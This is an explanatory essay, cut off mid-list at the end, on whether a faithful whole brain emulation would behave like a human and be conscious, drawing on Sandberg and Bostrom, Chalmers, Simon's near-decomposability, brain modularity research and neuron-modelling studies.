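# Would a faithful simulation of a whole human brain, built from modular parts, behave like a human and be conscious?

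## What exactly is being claimed?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, use the scan to work out what its parts are and how they interact, and run a model of those parts on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), described the goal as a model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original brain. Nobody has come near this for a human. A human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals, and up to 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between them, according to the *FAQ* of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent brain tissue. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped synapse by synapse was about one cubic millimetre, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report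 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose someone did build a faithful emulation of a whole human brain, and call it the copy. According to one line of reasoning, set out below, the copy would behave like a human and be conscious.

1. The states and interactions of the brain's parts fix its behaviour.
2. A computer can reproduce those states and interactions accurately enough.
3. So the copy behaves as a human brain does.
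4. Consciousness arises from the brain's modules and their interactions.
5. The copy has those modules and interactions.
6. So the copy is conscious.

Step (3) follows from (1) and (2). Step (6) follows from (4) and (5) and does not depend on (3). A person can therefore accept either half and reject the other, although the two look like one argument because both concern parts and interactions.

"Fix" in premise (1) is slightly too strong, because what a brain does also depends on signals from the senses and the rest of the body. The copy would therefore need some kind of body, physical or virtual, before it had any behaviour to compare. Most of the difficulty in the first half comes from the words "accurately enough" in premise (2).

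### Copying outputs and copying causes

A computer model can match a brain in two quite different ways. Sandberg and Bostrom separated them with a little notation. Describe a system by its state x at time t, the input I that it receives and the output O that it produces:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

The rule f turns the present state and input into the next state, and the rule g turns the state into visible output. A model with its own rules F and G is a simulation if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation gives the right outputs because the same things happen inside it, at whatever level of detail the modellers have chosen.

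Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The model lacks the information to do the same, because a diary captures only a little of a brain's output and a great many different brains could have written the same one.

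They also distinguish being an emulation from being an accurate one. They set minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation at all, and treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against a biological reference. Their threshold for "whole brain" is 90% of the neurons, so a human model could lack nearly ten billion neurons and still qualify. The copy in the argument is meant to be a faithful emulation, which requires much more than meeting these minimum requirements.

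### Three standards for "behaves like a human"

The weakest standard is that the simulation could pass for a human, though not necessarily a particular one. Alan Turing set this standard in his 1950 test, which a machine passes if its answers convince a questioner that it is a person. A simulation might pass even if nothing inside it resembled a brain.

A more demanding standard requires the full range of human capacities, including the ability to learn new ones over years. Sandberg and Bostrom call a model that meets this standard a "species generic" emulation. It would be a human-like agent but not a copy of any particular person.

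The most demanding standard is that the simulation act as one particular person would. Sandberg and Bostrom require an "individual" emulation's activity to resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's, and the emulation to keep most of that person's memories and skills. The most faithful emulation would pass a personalized Turing test, in which people who knew the original person could not tell the two apart.

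Even this last standard should require only that the copy stay within the range of behavior expected from the original under the same noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose. They point out that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until they dominate, so a copy and its original would drift apart however good the scan. This looser requirement seems the right reading of step (3), since two runs of the same living brain would presumably drift apart as well.

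The standard that step (3) has to meet depends on where the copy comes from. A model assembled from averaged data about many brains could at best be species generic. A model built from a scan of one person ought to act like that person, and if it acts like a human but not like the person scanned, the copying has gone wrong.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave a careful version of the behavioural half while asking whether machines will overtake human intelligence. It has three premises and a conclusion:

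- (i) The human brain is a machine.
- (ii) Humans will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- (iii) If they emulate it, there will be AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything, such as a disaster or a ban, that stops people from using a capacity they have.

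Chalmers defends (i) on the grounds that every organ of the body appears to be a system of law-governed parts interacting in law-governed ways, and he sees no reason to make the brain an exception. He defends (ii) by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that simulating them closely enough will emulate any machine. Premise (iii) is close to true by definition, because he defines emulation as simulating internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Anyone who doubts that a neuron-level model would act like a person is therefore questioning (ii) and, in the six-step argument, the words "accurately enough".

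Chalmers sorts the critics by the premise they attack. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but he also points out that his conclusion does not require the AI to be a computer in the ordinary sense. If Penrose is right that the brain uses quantum processes no algorithm can capture, engineers might still build an artificial device that uses them too. A defender of the copy cannot give this reply, because premise (2) is about what a computer can reproduce. If Penrose is right, Chalmers's conclusion may survive, but the copy cannot exist as a piece of software.

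Premise (1) would also be false if nonphysical processes affected the brain and could not be emulated, as a strong form of dualism holds. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, finds little evidence for one this strong, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that even a successful emulation of the brain might have no mind. Chalmers answers it here by stipulating that, for this argument, intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. He reasons that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. As a result, (iv) implies nothing about experience. He discusses experience in a later part of the paper, which he republished as *Mind Uploading* (2014). There he assumes that a perfect functional duplicate of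 a brain is possible, and argues separately that it would be conscious.

### What it takes to get to consciousness

In this argument, "conscious" means having subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that a creature has conscious experience if and only if there is something it is like to be that creature, for the creature itself. "Conscious" can also mean awake, attentive, or able to report on one's own thoughts, but the argument doesn't concern those senses.

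Nagel also saw that humanlike behaviour does not settle whether experience is present, because we can describe, without contradiction, robots that behave like people but experience nothing. He added in a footnote that perhaps such robots could not exist, because anything complex enough to behave like a person would have experiences. But if so, he wrote, nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. It would be a further fact about the world, and the argument needs that fact to get from (3) to (6). Premises (4) and (5) are meant to supply it.

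Skilled actors can produce all the behaviour of pain without feeling any, and a determined person can hide agony. Philosophers used such cases against behaviourism, the view that being in a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. The actor shows that behaviour alone is not enough for pain. But an actor faking pain differs inside from a person in pain, whereas the copy is supposed to match the original inside too, so the example leaves open whether behaviour with the right inner workings would be enough.

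According to functionalism, the simulation would be conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines a type of mental state by the role it plays in the system, regardless of its internal makeup. A deliberately crude functionalist account defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of neural firing may play that role. On this account, an android would be in pain if a state of its silicon chip played the same role.

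Applying this to a whole brain takes a more exact idea of what has to match, and Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, supplies one. To give a system's functional organization is to specify:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- rules for how each component's state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the system's inputs, and how the outputs depend on the previous states.

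The specification leaves open what the components are made of. A physical system has the organization if we can divide it into the specified number of parts, each with the specified number of states, and the causal relations among them follow the rules. A brain has many organizations, because we can divide it coarsely or finely. Chalmers notes that even the two hemispheres probably realize a simple two-component organization. That is too coarse to matter, so he stipulates a grain fine enough to determine the system's behavioural dispositions, and thinks that in the brain the level of neurons is probably fine enough. Two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, because otherwise a sleeping brain would count as a match for a waking one with the same organization.

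The phrase "modules and interactions" in premises (4) and (5) is ambiguous. If it means living cells that exchange ions and chemicals, (4) is easy to grant, since almost everyone who thinks brains produce consciousness thinks these cells are involved, but (5) is false, because a computer contains no such cells. If it means functional organization, (5) may be true, but (4) becomes a form of functionalism, which people who hold that consciousness is essentially biological reject. The argument is valid only if the phrase keeps one meaning throughout and (4) implies that any system with the right organization would be conscious. Chalmers defends a claim of that strength, which he calls organizational invariance. The much weaker claim that human consciousness happens to come from interacting neurons is not enough to establish (6).

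Brain modellers have been less definite about consciousness than about behaviour. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, told Kushner (2010), in *The Man Who Builds Brains*, that he believed consciousness was an emergent phenomenon, like the shift from a liquid to a gas, and that it was hard to say how much detail it needed to emerge. A working scientist might put premise (4) this way, but it is a belief that doesn't specify which properties of the brain produce consciousness. The Blue Brain Project was confident in its later FAQ that closely copied tissue behaves like real tissue. But it answered the question of whether a digital human brain would be conscious by saying that no one knows what consciousness requires, and that "simulating consciousness is not the same as consciousness itself".

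Sandberg and Bostrom had drawn the same line. They thought none of their success criteria, up to filling a human social role, relied on a strong metaphysical assumption. But they said the criterion that the emulation have subjective experiences did rely on one, multiple realizability, the thesis that different physical materials can support the same mental state.

### Units, regions and replaceable parts

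The phrase "modular parts" is also ambiguous. It can mean small units, usually neurons, though Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation go down through proteins to single molecules. It can mean functional regions such as the visual cortex, whose neurons interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. It can also mean parts in the engineer's sense, which have known interfaces and can be swapped for others with the same inputs and outputs without disturbing the rest of the system. The silicon chip in Chalmers's thought experiments is a part of this last kind. It replaces one neuron, using tiny transducers to convert incoming electrical signals and ions into digital form and to convert the results back.

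A brain could be modular in one of these ways and not in the others. Premises (1) and (2) require only small units. A model that represents every neuron and every influence between neurons doesn't need borders between regions, and the parts it represents don't have to be removable from a living brain. Borders matter when someone wants to build the copy one region at a time, or to save effort by replacing a whole region with a simpler device. For example, a device might turn the visual cortex's inputs into its usual outputs through a different internal process. The whole would behave the same, so step (3) would stand. But the neuron-level interactions inside that region would be gone, and if consciousness depends on them, premise (5) would be false of the copy, even though an outside observer could not detect the difference from its behaviour.

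## Can a brain be rebuilt from separate parts?

Clear borders between brain regions would let builders copy the brain one region at a time. They could model the visual cortex, compare the model with recordings from real visual cortex, and fix the errors before joining it to models of other regions. If every region strongly affected every other, no region would behave normally on its own, and the builders could check little until they had built the whole brain.

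In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gave an example of how many trials it can save to test parts separately. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly would need, on average, to try half of the 100^10 possibilities, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 tries. A brain model has vastly more than ten unknown settings. Testing a part alone is like listening for the click, because it can show whether that part's settings are right before the others are known.

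### Near-decomposability

Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so their inner details make no difference.

His illustration was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, but only thin partitions separate the cubicles within each room. Suppose the cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, the cubicles within a room will have nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at almost one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change from then on.

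Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference between them. If we put these rates in a table, with the cubicles listed room by room along both sides, the large values all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Few conceivable systems have such a table, and fewer still if ε has to be very small, but Simon thought such systems were common in nature.

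Simon had an evolutionary reason for expecting this. In his example, two watchmakers build watches with 1,000 parts and face a 1% chance of interruption each time they add a part. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. The other's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every interruption, and Simon estimated that he takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. Evolution should likewise reach complex forms much faster when the intermediate forms are stable. This explains fairly well why bodies have cells and organs, but it's weaker evidence about how strongly the finished parts affect each other. Simon remarked that nerve cells are unusual because they allow "very specific strong interactions at great distances".

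Neurons also respond differently from cubicles. Heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference, so a weak link always has a weak effect. A neuron either fires or doesn't, and when it is close to its threshold, a small input from far away can determine which. The commentary *Simon on complexity* (2013) identifies this kind of nonlinearity as a problem for near-decomposability in general.

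### Two other meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made modules famous in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), but he was describing parts of the mind rather than parts of the brain. A Fodor module, such as the system that analyses speech sounds, works quickly and automatically on one kind of information. Most importantly, it cannot draw on what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with differently pointed ends look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Fodor expected such modules to have their own neural machinery and to break down in characteristic ways.

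Fodor concluded that deciding what to believe is not modular, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant. So even if he was right about everything, his modules cover perception and language processing but leave out much of what a copy would need to hold a humanlike conversation.

Network scientists mean something else again. They draw the brain as a set of nodes, which may be neurons or regions, and look for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced the usual score for a proposed division into modules in 2004:

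Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of links inside a module, m is the number of links in the whole network, and d is the sum of the degrees of the module's nodes, where a node's degree is its number of links. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second is roughly the share we would expect inside it if we rewired the network at random but kept every node's degree the same.

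Two triangles joined by a single link have 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 links, so m = 7. If each triangle is a module, then each has L = 3 and d = 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, because one corner of each triangle also has the joining link. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Moving one of the two joined corners into the other triangle's module lowers Q to about 0.12. Putting all six nodes into one module gives exactly 0.

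Brain networks generally have a higher Q than random networks with the same degrees, and Olaf Sporns and Richard Betzel reviewed much of this work in *Modular Brain Networks* (2016). But a high Q doesn't mean that researchers can model the modules separately, because the formula measures only where the links are, not what passes along them. The one link between the triangles might carry the signal that sets the pace for the whole of the other triangle.

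In the crustacean stomach, a fast rhythmic circuit and a slower one drive different movements. *Coordination of fast and slow rhythmic neuronal circuits* describes an experiment that replaced a synapse between the two with a computed equivalent, so that its timing and strength could be varied. The slower circuit needed this one connection to keep its normal period. A model that left out the connection because the circuits looked like separate modules would therefore get the slower rhythm wrong.

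### Local damage and brain-wide activity

The oldest evidence that the human brain has separate parts comes from brain damage. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both medial temporal lobes from the patient H.M. to treat his epilepsy. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a conversation, and he improved at drawing in a mirror over several days without remembering practising. Another patient, L.M., lost most of her ability to see movement after damage towards the back of her brain on both sides, but could still recognise objects and colours. Even patients whose hemispheres surgeons have largely disconnected can manage most of daily life normally.

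Such cases make it hard to believe that every region does a bit of everything. But they do not show that the damaged region performed the lost function by itself. Removing a car's fuel pump stops the car, even though the pump does not turn the wheels. The cases also do not show that the surviving regions work exactly as before.

Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in *Neural Reuse* (2010) that most brain regions have several functions. He pooled 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering 11 kinds of task, such as vision, language, memory and reasoning, and found that a typical large region was active in about nine of the 11. Broca's area, known for its role in speech, is also involved in movement tasks. Anderson argued that new abilities mostly come from combining old circuits in new ways, so language and reasoning differ more in how regions work together than in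 which regions they use.

Brain imaging is coarse, though, so a region active in nine kinds of task might contain nine separate populations of neurons. Even if the same neurons are reused across tasks, a brain could still be built from parts, just as programmers use the same subroutine in many programs. But reuse does undermine the plan of replacing a region with a simpler device that performs a single function. A device that did only what Broca's area does in speech would leave the copy impaired in ways its builders had not thought to test.

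Recordings from single neurons show more detail. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published the most comprehensive such survey of a mammal, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025). The groups recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories as the mice all did the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a small wheel with its front paws. The mouse got water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and a short wait for a wrong one. The patch was sometimes too faint to see, but for long runs of trials it was four times as likely to appear on one side as the other, so mice that had noticed this could guess better than chance.

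The team inserted 699 probes into 279 brain areas. They picked up signals from 621,733 units, many of which mixed several cells, and 75,708 of these passed strict tests for being single neurons. Their main analyses covered 201 regions. The task variables differed greatly in how widely they showed up:

- The side of the visual stimulus correlated with the firing of only about 0.5% of neurons in the first 100 milliseconds, after the team controlled for other variables. The signal appeared first in the classic visual areas.
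- The upcoming choice correlated with about 4% of neurons in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. The strongest signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and many areas of the cortex had weaker ones.
- The team could tell from the activity of nearly every region whether the mouse had just received a reward.
- They could read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions, or 81%.

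Meshulam and colleagues concluded that their data rule out models in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour. That seems right, but it doesn't show that all these regions are needed, because the recordings are correlational. The reward signal may largely reflect licking, and the team mention earlier experiments in which researchers silenced a region with task-related activity and the animal's behaviour hardly changed. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* describes a similar mismatch in fruit flies. Activating a small, defined cluster of neurons can set off courtship or aggression, yet when a fly walks, activity spreads well beyond the cells needed for walking.

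Some of the spread may be compatible with near-decomposability. If movement sends one common signal to the whole brain, each region depends on the rest in the aggregate way Simon described, and a modeller could supply the same signal to every regional model. The timing is harder to fit into his scheme. In the mouse, the visual signal reached its relay in the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120. Each of Simon's rooms reaches an even temperature long before much heat passes between them, but these brain regions exchange signals many times during one decision. A model of the visual cortex alone would need realistic, moment-by-moment input from elsewhere. The team also found that most of the activity they recorded had no clear relation to the task, so nobody yet knows what much of that input would be.

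### Swapping in artificial parts

Biologists have rebuilt at least one very small neural circuit from its parts. *Modeling of neuron-semiconductor interactions in neuronal networks interfaced with silicon chips* (2009) describes a 1990 experiment in which researchers isolated three neurons that they suspected of producing a pond snail's breathing rhythm and grew them in a dish. No single neuron or pair produced the rhythm, but when all three connected, they produced a rhythm that matched the one in the intact animal. The parts and their interactions were enough to reproduce the rhythm in this case, although every part was a living cell.

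Replacing a living cell with a machine is closer to what the copy requires. Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, connected an electronic neuron to living neurons from the stomach of a California spiny lobster. The lobster uses a circuit of 14 neurons to move food rhythmically from its stomach into the rest of its gut. According to a press release from the researchers' university (UCSD, 1999), the team disturbed the rhythm by removing crucial neurons, then restored it with a device made from $7.50 worth of parts. The device needed to track only three variables, according to the release, whereas a detailed description of the living cell would involve hundreds.

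Pinto, Varona and other members of the same team described the experiment more narrowly in a later paper, *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*. They wrote that the device replaced one pacemaker neuron in its interaction with two others, which the researchers had isolated from the rest of the circuit. In the animal, the pacemaker also inhibits other neurons by releasing a chemical transmitter, which an electronic circuit cannot do. Pinto and colleagues then built a more complex version with four variables, adjusted the shape of its output to resemble a living cell's, and coupled it electrically to one neuron of the lobster circuit. With positive coupling, the two fired their bursts together, but the individual spikes within the bursts did not line up. This was good enough for a stomach rhythm but might not be for a circuit in which the exact timing of spikes matters.

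Living tissue can also adjust to an artificial neuron. In *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, Prinz and Marder connected an extra, computer-simulated neuron to a lobster circuit. It slowed the circuit's rhythm, and the living part then responded by speeding up. So a hybrid may work partly because its living cells compensate for a poor replacement, and this help would disappear as more parts became artificial. The UCSD team planned to keep replacing the lobster's neurons one by one, which would have been a small, real version of the philosophers' thought experiment about replacing every neuron in a brain.

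The best-known device of this kind for humans is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested it in 2018 on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. The researchers recorded neurons in two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, while patients looked at images they would later have to pick out. They used the successful trials to build a mathematical model that predicted CA1's firing from CA3's. They then stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern on later trials. Short-term memory performance improved by about 37%, and memory after a longer delay by about 35%.

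This was an impressive result, but the word "prosthesis" is misleading because the patients still had their hippocampi. The device recorded from a small sample of neurons and sent pulses to one part of the hippocampus while a patient viewed an image. The living tissue still stored and retrieved the memory. A follow-up by Brent Roeder and colleagues in 2024 used fixed stimulation patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and image type, and roughly a third of those changes were for the worse. Neither trial tested whether a machine could replace a missing hippocampus.

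### Many circuits, one rhythm

A replacement part might produce exactly the right output and still work differently inside from the original. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this with a computer model of the lobster rhythm that had three neurons, one for each main type of cell in the circuit, and seven synapses. They prepared five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero up to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost still. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

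To decide which model circuits were realistic, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 real lobsters, including its period and the length of each cell type's bursts. A circuit passed if all 15 features fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average, and 452,516 circuits did. These circuits included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength in the tested range. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with very similar rhythms, although all the synaptic and membrane strengths they compare differ at least threefold.

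The settings still matter, since about 98% of the circuits failed. The ones that passed had settings that balanced one another. The model was also simplified, and Prinz and colleagues point out that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work in the presence of the various chemicals that modulate the real circuit.

Healthy lobsters probably differ a good deal in their synapses while producing much the same rhythm, so small errors in measuring a synapse won't necessarily ruin a copied circuit's behaviour. But builders can't work out a circuit's settings from its normal output, because hundreds of thousands of combinations produce that output and only one of them matches the animal they are trying to copy.

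Circuits that produce the same rhythm by different mechanisms can respond differently when conditions change. In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (2022), Morozova, Newstein and Marder connected pairs of living crab neurons with artificial synapses so that the two cells inhibited each other and fired in alternation. In some pairs, the silent neuron escaped from inhibition and took over. In others, the active neuron stopped and released its partner. Both kinds alternated normally at first, but the escape circuits withstood warming much better. A modulatory current restored the rhythm in release circuits but did little in escape circuits.

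A copy whose circuits all matched the original's on an ordinary day might therefore respond quite differently to a fever or a drug. That would count against it under the strictest of the three behavioural standards, acting as one particular person would. This risk is also a practical reason to emulate each part, reproducing its internal causes as well as its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that recordings of undisturbed activity often don't determine a model's settings. They recommend stimulating or silencing chosen neurons and checking that the model responds as the tissue does.

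### Does the copy need modules?

Premise (1), that the states and interactions of the brain's parts fix its behaviour, does not depend on whether the brain is modular. If every neuron strongly influenced every other, their states and interactions would still determine what the brain did. Simon similarly said that a complex whole is more than the sum of its parts only in a practical sense, because working out the whole from the parts is hard.

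Modularity matters more to premise (2), that a computer can reproduce those states and interactions accurately enough. It would make measuring, fitting and testing much easier. The evidence suggests that builders could get some of this benefit but could not rely on it. Damage to one place can remove one ability and spare others, which helps show what a model of that region has to do. But regions exchange signals too quickly, and share too much of the work, for builders to perfect each one in isolation and expect the assembled brain to behave correctly. They would have to test the whole brain again, both by watching it run and by disturbing it.

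None of this is an objection to the copy in principle, because a neuron-by-neuron model doesn't need borders between brain regions. The modeller still has to treat each neuron as a separate part, assuming that what happens inside a cell affects other cells only through the signals included in the model. The rest of the cell's chemistry can then be left out or summarised. This is near-decomposability again, at a much smaller scale. Simon observed that scientists routinely treat complicated things as elementary units, and that the careful ones "usually get away with it". If cells affect each other in important ways that the model omits, the modellers will have to add those effects or start from smaller parts.

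## How much detail must a copy keep to behave like a human?

Suppose that physical causes determine how a brain responds to its inputs, and that a computer can calculate their effects with errors too small to change the behaviour. A copy that runs the calculation must then behave as the brain would, because any difference in behaviour would need a cause, and the copy already includes every cause that matters. This argument for step (3) doesn't require anyone to know how brains produce thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how those parts change state, and that they could have both without learning how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness.

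This reasoning doesn't establish which causes matter. If the motion of every atom mattered, nobody could build the copy in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore assume "scale separation", which means that at some scale between the atom and the whole brain, the larger and slower processes are not sensitive to the details of the smaller and faster ones. Physicists can predict how a laser's light builds up without following individual atoms because lasers have this property. Turbulent fluids don't, so large-scale predictions about them fail unless the model includes the small eddies. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like a turbulent fluid at every scale.

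They also mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This result is a reason not to average over groups of neurons, but it doesn't show whether a model can average over the molecules inside each neuron, which are far smaller.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which someone might model a brain, adapting a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. From level 4 on, each level keeps what the previous level represents and adds more detail.

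| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2. Region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3. Population model | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking network | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages, currents and the effects of modulating chemicals |
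| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and metabolites in each part of a cell |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8. Protein complexes | The states of assembled proteins |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those assemblies sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

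Models near the top of the table need less computing power but much more understanding of the brain, because the modeller has to know what a whole region does. Models near the bottom use well-understood physics but need enormous amounts of data and computation.

The level of detail needed depends on what behaviour the copy must reproduce. A level 1 program might pass for a human, but behaving like a particular person is much harder, and Fiala thought it probably required at least level 4. One reason to doubt that level 3 is enough is that some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of less than five milliseconds. A model that stores only average firing rates cannot represent this.

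In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most respondents thought emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9. The poll is weak evidence because it records the guesses of a small group already interested in emulation. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still considered it a central, unresolved question which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

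### Models of a single neuron

The simplest widely used model of a firing neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike (the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to others) and resets the voltage.

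Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds. A steady input with RI = 15 millivolts can raise the voltage only to −55, so the neuron never fires. With RI = 30, the voltage climbs towards −40 and crosses the threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the voltage then resets to −70 and climbs again, the neuron fires about 45 times a second.

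In this model, the modeller writes in the spike by hand. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in 1952 how a spike arises from the flow of ions through the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the last three terms are a sodium current, a potassium current and a leak. Each g is the maximum conductance of that type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each variable has its own equation, in which its rate of change depends on the voltage. A rise in voltage opens sodium gates, which let in current and raise the voltage further. Then the sodium gates shut and potassium gates open, which lowers the voltage again. Such a model can represent a drug that blocks sodium channels, but the integrate-and-fire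 equation can't because it has no term for them.

The extra realism takes much more computation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2004 comparison by Eugene Izhikevich, who estimated that an integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond and can show 3 of the biological features on his list. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 1,200 and can show 19. Izhikevich's own model can show 21 with only 13 operations, because it imitates the pattern of firing without representing the ion channels behind it. In the terms used earlier, it simulates a neuron rather than emulating it. A network of such neurons might still emulate a brain at level 4, since that level leaves out ion channels.

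All these models treat the neuron as a single point with one voltage. Real neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, long branches along which the voltage varies. Multi-compartment models divide the branches into short sections, each with its own voltage and channels, and calculate the current flowing between neighbours. A signal's effect in such a model depends on where on the cell it arrives. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes experiments showing that certain calcium channels can let a dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. An integrate-and-fire neuron can't do this with two excitatory inputs, because the second always pushes the voltage further up. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain with one compartment per synapse would take about a million billion compartments.

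In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a single neuron is by finding how large an artificial neural network had to be to predict its output. They started with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly. They then took a multi-compartment model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, fed it random inputs for more than 200 hours of simulated time, and trained networks to predict in which milliseconds it would fire. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) gives the details.

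A good fit took five to eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike about 99% of the time. When the team removed the neuron's NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the voltage around them, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Most of the complexity therefore came from how these receptors interact with the branches. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* used the same method to compare human neurons with rat neurons from the same layers of cortex, and the networks predicted the human neurons less accurately at every depth tested.

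These results make it risky to build the copy from integrate-and-fire neurons, but they don't show that each neuron needs a huge model. The number of layers depends partly on the kind of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model designed to resemble a neuron more closely, which accurately predicted the same simulated rat cell with only 8,104 adjustable numbers. Both studies tested their networks against a detailed simulation rather than a living cell, so their results can't account for anything the simulation left out.

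The simulated rat cell also did not learn anything. Beniaguev points out that a full description of a neuron needs one rule that turns inputs into spikes and another that changes the neuron's settings as a result of its history. The trained networks capture only the first rule.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their report, list what a model needs to count as a minimal brain emulation. It must:

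- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
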